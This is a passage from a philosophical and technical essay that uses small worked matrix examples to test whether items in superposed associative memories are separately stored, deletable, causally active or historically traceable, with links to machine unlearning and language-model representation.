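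*Separate causal activity* means that one item can help produce a result while another item in the same store does nothing. Ramsey and colleagues require this too, along with an identifiable state that is active or inactive. Clark requires that individual beliefs have effects, but not that each one is a distinct state of the network.

*Separate history* means that each stored item has its own causal chain back to the event that produced it. Robins and Langland-Hassan both read Martin and Deutscher's causal theory as requiring this. Robins concludes that one can't accept both distributed traces and the causal theory, not that distributed traces are wrong. Ramsey and colleagues don't require separate history, and Sutton and O'Brien, as well as Langland-Hassan, think that remembering is possible without it. A memory could lack separate history even if it stored every item in its own row. If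 each row held the average of several evenings, we could delete one row or see which row the system had read, but no row would trace back to a single evening.

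## Testing whether retrievable items are separately stored

The four standards are easier to apply to a memory when we know everything in it. The 49 weights of the five-city memory are the sum of five grids, one each for Lima, Paris, Cairo, Oslo and Quito. Four of the five cities return the right country, so they meet the first standard, separate retrieval. The other three standards, removal, causal activity and history, also concern the weights, so correct answers alone can't show whether the cities meet them.

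### Deleting a pair by subtraction

Subtracting the grid for Lima and Peru deletes that pair exactly, as it did in the three-city matrix of the opening section. Each score falls by the product of two overlaps, one between the cue and Lima's key and one between the candidate target and Peru:

| Cue | Peru | France | Egypt | Norway | Ecuador |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, before | 41 | 27 | 25 | −13 | 31 |
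| Lima, after | −8 | −8 | 4 | −20 | 24 |
| Quito, before | 53 | 31 | 37 | −9 | 51 |
| Quito, after | 32 | 16 | 28 | −12 | 48 |

Quito's key has an overlap of 3 with Lima's, and Peru has an overlap of 7 with itself, so Peru's score for Quito falls by 21. Ecuador's falls by only 3. Quito, which returned the wrong country from the full memory, now returns Ecuador. Paris, Cairo and Oslo still return the right countries.

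The subtraction removes one pair's term and leaves the others unchanged, but it can still change another pair's answer. Lima's key now returns Ecuador instead of nothing, because Quito's key is the most similar one left, whereas Henry, who forgot where the car keys were, has no substitute answer.

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden discrete code would seriously undermine their argument. Subtraction resembles their word-processor case in that someone with the right knowledge can erase one item that nobody could find by inspecting the numbers. But you can erase a sentence from a computer without knowing its wording, using addresses that the computer's own records contain. To erase Lima's pair from the matrix, you need both vectors, which together are the whole item.

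If the keys were at right angles, Lima's key alone would be enough to work out the grid, because presenting it would return a multiple of Peru with no cross-talk. In the five-city memory, presenting it instead returns seven times Peru, minus France, minus Egypt, minus three times Norway, plus three times Ecuador. Anyone who used that vector as Lima's target would also subtract parts of the other four countries.

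### Deleting a pair from optimised weights

Training a network like Network A adjusts all the weights together rather than adding one grid per item. A memory with d = 2 is enough to show how this affects removing an item. Suppose Rome (1, 0) is paired with Italy (1, −1), and Bern (1, 1) with Switzerland (1, 1). The outer-product rule fails for these pairs because its matrix gives Italy and Switzerland the same score for Rome. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 2) returns both targets exactly.

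Subtracting the grid for Bern and Switzerland from this matrix doesn't restore a memory of Rome alone. Rome's key then returns (0, −2) instead of (1, −1). Two other methods work better, but they give different results:

- We can subtract the product of Switzerland and (0, 1), the corrected key that the pseudo-inverse rule uses for Bern. The rows become (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Rome still returns Italy exactly, and Bern returns (0, 0).
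- We can rebuild the memory without Bern, using the smallest matrix that returns Italy for Rome. Its rows are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Bern's key now returns Italy, because it overlaps with Rome's.

The first method deletes Bern's answer but leaves a trace of Bern, since a memory built only from Rome would not return zero for a key so similar to Rome's. The second method undoes Bern's storage.

We can also check how much of the matrix is due to each pair by rebuilding it without that pair. Leaving out Bern changes the weights by the rows (0, 0) and (0, 2), and leaving out Rome changes them by (0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, 1.5). If each pair had its own share of the weights, these two changes would add up to the whole matrix. Their sum is (0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, 3.5), which is a different matrix.

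Some better weights mix the pairs less thoroughly. The sparse-repair construction of Barnfield and colleagues multiplies each key only by its own target, although the strength of each correction depends on all the other pairs. Ordinary training, by contrast, adds each key's product with the right target and subtracts its products with the competing ones, so the trained weights combine every key with every target.

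Barnfield and colleagues calculated how such weights change when one pair is missing, for training on their looser criterion with a penalty on large weights. A missing pair affects about n terms of the loss, because its target was a competitor for every other key. The whole matrix therefore shifts, though no score between the remaining pairs changes by much more than about 1/d. To a good approximation, the shift is the pair's own grid, distorted in a way that depends on all the other pairs and multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. This factor shrinks as the pair's winning margin grows, from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.05 at a margin of 3. Removing a pair that wins easily, perhaps because the others support it, therefore changes the weights little.

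Someone who knew every stored pair could therefore compute nearly the right matrix to subtract, but knowing only the pair to be deleted is not enough.

The same problem arises in machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget some of its training data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called amnesiac machine learning, which logs the weight changes that each data point causes during training and later subtracts them. This takes much less computation than retraining, but it does not remove the deleted points' influence on later training steps, which were computed from weights those points had already changed. Another method, SISA, splits the data into groups and trains a separate network on each, so a deletion requires retraining only one network. The removal is exact because the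 groups were kept separate during training.

### Reading a list of items from the weights

Removal by subtraction assumes that we know which items went in, and the opening section showed that the weights alone don't tell us. Another memory with d = 2 shows how wide the choice is. Delhi (1, 1) goes with India (1, −1), and Tokyo (1, −1) goes with Japan (1, 1). The outer-product rule gives the rows (2, 0) and (0, −2). The same matrix is also the exact sum of the grids for other pairs:

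| List | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| What we stored | (1, 1) with (1, −1) | (1, −1) with (1, 1) |
| Alternative 1 | (1, 0) with (2, 0) | (0, 1) with (0, −2) |
| Alternative 2 | (1, 0) with (2, 2) | (1, 1) with (0, −2) |

There are infinitely many more alternatives, because any two keys that don't lie on one line can be given targets that produce this matrix. Alternative 2 pairs Delhi's key with the wrong target, but its other pair adds the difference, so Delhi's key still returns twice India.

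The number of items is just as uncertain. Any matrix with 1,000 rows and columns can be written as a sum of at most 1,000 single-pair grids, even if it stores 46,500 pairs. Knowing all the keys wouldn't be enough to recover the targets either, because 46,500 targets with 1,000 entries each contain 46.5 million unknown numbers, and the matrix gives only a million equations.

Conversely, many matrices can store the same list. Giorlandino and colleagues describe the matrices that retrieve a given list as a cone. For Delhi and Tokyo, we can work out the cone by hand. India and Japan have the same first entry, so the top row of the matrix has no effect on which of them scores higher. Both cities return the right country whenever the bottom-right weight is negative and larger in magnitude than the bottom-left one. A quarter of random matrices satisfy this condition.

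The weights determine which items the matrix holds only once someone supplies a set of keys and a set of candidate targets, because each key then has a highest-scoring candidate. With the keys for Delhi and Tokyo and the candidates India and Japan, the matrix gives the first list in the table. With the keys and targets of alternative 1, it gives that alternative's list, also without error.

Matching every key with a candidate doesn't prove that a matrix has stored the pairs, because any matrix, even a random one, does this. Evidence of storage comes from checking the matches against an independent record of the correct pairs. With 1,000 keys and 1,000 candidates, a random matrix matches one key correctly on average, so getting all 1,000 right almost certainly isn't luck.

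### Which pair produced the answer

To test for separate causal activity in the five-city memory, we can split each score into the contributions of the five stored pairs:

| Stored pair | Peru's score for Lima | Peru's score for Quito | Ecuador's score for Quito |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, Peru | 49 | 21 | 3 |
| Paris, France | −5 | 15 | −3 |
| Cairo, Egypt | −3 | 9 | 3 |
| Oslo, Norway | −3 | 1 | −1 |
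| Quito, Ecuador | 3 | 7 | 49 |
| Total | 41 | 53 | 51 |

If any nonzero contribution counts as activity, all five pairs are active in every retrieval, which is roughly how Ramsey and colleagues describe their networks. Clark's test, which compares what happens with and without an item, is more selective. It shows that Lima's key returns Peru because of Lima's own pair, since removing that pair changes the answer and removing any one of the others does not.

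It is more accurate to attribute the wrong answer for Quito to the pairs for Lima, Paris and Cairo together than to any single pair. Peru wins by 2 points, and removing any one of these three pairs would give Ecuador the win. Removing Oslo's pair would produce a tie. Quito's own pair adds 7 points to Peru's score, but Peru would have won without it.

We could therefore say an item acted on its own if the answer depends on its term and on no other single term. Large memories with random items usually meet this standard. In the opening section's example of 10,000 pairs with d = 1,000, each of the other pairs contributes only about 0.001 to a score, so none of them alone changes the answer unless the result is nearly a tie. But if two pairs are similar, with an overlap of 0.8 between their keys and also between their targets, each contributes 0.64 to the other's score.

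For a memory of this kind, the table supports Forster and Saidel's reply to Ramsey and colleagues in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*. However, how the output divides among the pairs depends on the list we start from. When Delhi is the cue, under the list we actually stored, the whole output of (2, −2) comes from Delhi's pair and Tokyo's contributes nothing. Under alternative 2, the same output is the sum of (2, 2) from one pair and (0, −4) from the other, so both are active. The weights and the output are identical in the two accounts, and only the record of what we stored favours the first.

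### Two histories, one set of weights

That record is a matter of history, which the weights don't preserve. If something subtracts the grid for Kent's accident and Gray's report later adds it back, the weights are the same as if the grid had never been subtracted.

You can't recover the full history of an itemised memory either, because deleting a row and writing it back leaves the same list. With superposed weights, histories with entirely different contents can also produce the same result. For example, one person could have stored Delhi and Tokyo, and another the two pairs of alternative 1, and both would end up with the same weights.

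In *Representing the past*, Robins argues that an event's influence on a distributed network washes out as later events change the same connections. Whether this happens depends on the storage rule. In an outer-product sum, each item's grid remains in full no matter how many others are added, and we can still subtract it exactly years later. However, nothing in the weights shows that it is there.

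Thudi and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in networks trained by gradient descent. Each training step averages the weight changes from a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. (In the small memory, a batch with Delhi and Tokyo gives exactly the same update as a batch with the two pairs of alternative 1.) To find a substitute for a batch, they drew random batches and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. In what they call forging, they replace every batch that contains a certain example, which produces a training record without that example but leaves the model almost unchanged.

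They compare the situation to a castle built from borrowed Lego blocks. If two friends lent you identical blocks and one wants hers back, you could give her the other friend's unused block and leave the castle as it is. They conclude that nobody can prove unlearning by examining the finished weights, or even the weights at every step, so an auditor has to examine the procedure.

Coincidences of this kind are rarer in real training than in the small matrix. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites an earlier finding that exact forging is unrealistic in computer arithmetic because rounding errors grow during training. It also proves that, for linear regression and one-layer networks, the set of substitute data shrinks in proportion to the allowed error. A dataset chosen at random would therefore almost never reproduce another's weights. But according to the survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting*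 (2025), deliberate forgeries can have errors as small as one in a million, which is small enough to pass existing checks of the training record. Weights can thus be good evidence of what a model learned from, as long as nobody had a reason to fake them.

### What a count of correct answers shows

The capacity limits apply to random pairs, whose targets can't be predicted from one another. If a memory gives far more correct answers than its limit allows, some of those answers must follow from others.

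In an extreme case, 1,000 keys of length 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, 0.36° apart, and the target for each key is the vector a quarter turn further round. Adding up the outer products of each target with its key gives a matrix with rows (0, −500) and (500, 0). This matrix turns any vector by 90° and makes it 500 times longer, so it retrieves every target correctly up to that scaling. It has four weights, or 128 bits in the usual 32-bit format, whereas specifying an arbitrary assignment of 1,000 targets to 1,000 keys would take about 10,000 bits.

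Now we delete the pair with key (1, 0) by exact subtraction. The rows become (0, −500) and (499, 0). The deleted key returns (0, 499), which still points exactly at its target, so the memory retrieves the pair even though we have removed its term. The outputs for other keys move by at most 0.06°, too little to change any answer. We could delete 998 of the 1,000 pairs and keep every answer, provided that the last two keys are at right angles. Any 2 × 2 matrix that returns the other 999 targets exactly must also return this one, because two of those pairs already determine all four weights.

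In this memory, 1,000 items are individually retrievable, but the weights are a sum of 1,000 terms and no item is stored independently of the rest. Larger models show the same effect. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that an image generator produced pictures of SpongeBob although its carefully chosen, openly licensed training data contained none. Classifiers retrained without certain examples also sometimes still include the right labels for them among their predictions. The paper concludes that developers should control what a model produces instead of trying to show which data shaped its weights. These results mean that a correct answer doesn't show that the item was ever stored, and that a deletion can succeed without changing the answer.

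To draw a conclusion from a high count of retrievable items, we need to compare it with the right limit. If the matrix with d = 4,096 from the section on language models seems to exceed its limit for random pairs, either the pairs aren't random or the memory isn't a single linear matrix with fixed vectors. The number of bits in the matrix sets a firmer limit. It has 16.8 million weights of 16 bits each, and an arbitrary assignment of about 11 million answers would use all of those bits. If training changed only the matrix, and it gives far more correct answers than that, the facts must share structure.

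A count below the limit is weaker evidence, because it leaves room for separate storage without showing that the memory uses it. If we put the 1,000 circle pairs into a matrix with d = 1,000, the count would be far below the limit of 46,500, but a quarter turn would still be enough to produce every answer. Network A had 73 adjustable numbers for 16 true-or-false judgements, but a rule about totals reproduces all 16 judgements.

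Some descriptions of language models assume that retrievable items are separately stored. On this view, a model is a look-up table, a list of inputs and their outputs written into its parameters, which it reads with some randomness. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that this account is incomplete. A multiplication table up to 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12, so correct answers to new inputs are evidence that a model is not just a look-up table.

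One of Yetman's examples is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on millions of move sequences from the board game Othello without being told the rules. When its training data left out a quarter of the possible games, 99.98% of its moves in ordinary games were still legal. In another study, a language model saw 60 examples that matched numerical colour codes to names, then had to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the examples were scrambled. It did about as well (36%) when the researchers rotated the whole colour space, which made the individual pairs unfamiliar but kept the relations between them.

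These results rule out a table that only returns exact matches, at least for these tasks. They are weaker evidence about separate storage, because memories with and without it can both handle new inputs. Yetman considers the reply that language models are more like fuzzy tables, which group similar inputs together. A translation table that had stored "kitten" but not "kitty" could match the two by their shared pairs of letters and return the French word "chaton". Yetman answers that such groups are already representations of the input. That may be right, but the fuzzy table still has a row for each group, and each row could be deleted separately. The circle memory has no rows, and it handles new keys even better, since it turns any vector by exactly 90°.

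Othello moves and colours follow patterns, but many facts that people ask language models about don't. No rule gives the birth dates of the invented people in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, so a model that reliably gets thousands of them right must hold information about each person that it couldn't derive from the others. An outer-product sum, a matrix trained to its optimum and a plain list could all hold that information. Deleting one birth date would mean subtracting a term from the sum, adjusting the matrix with a calculation involving all the other people, or removing a row from the list.
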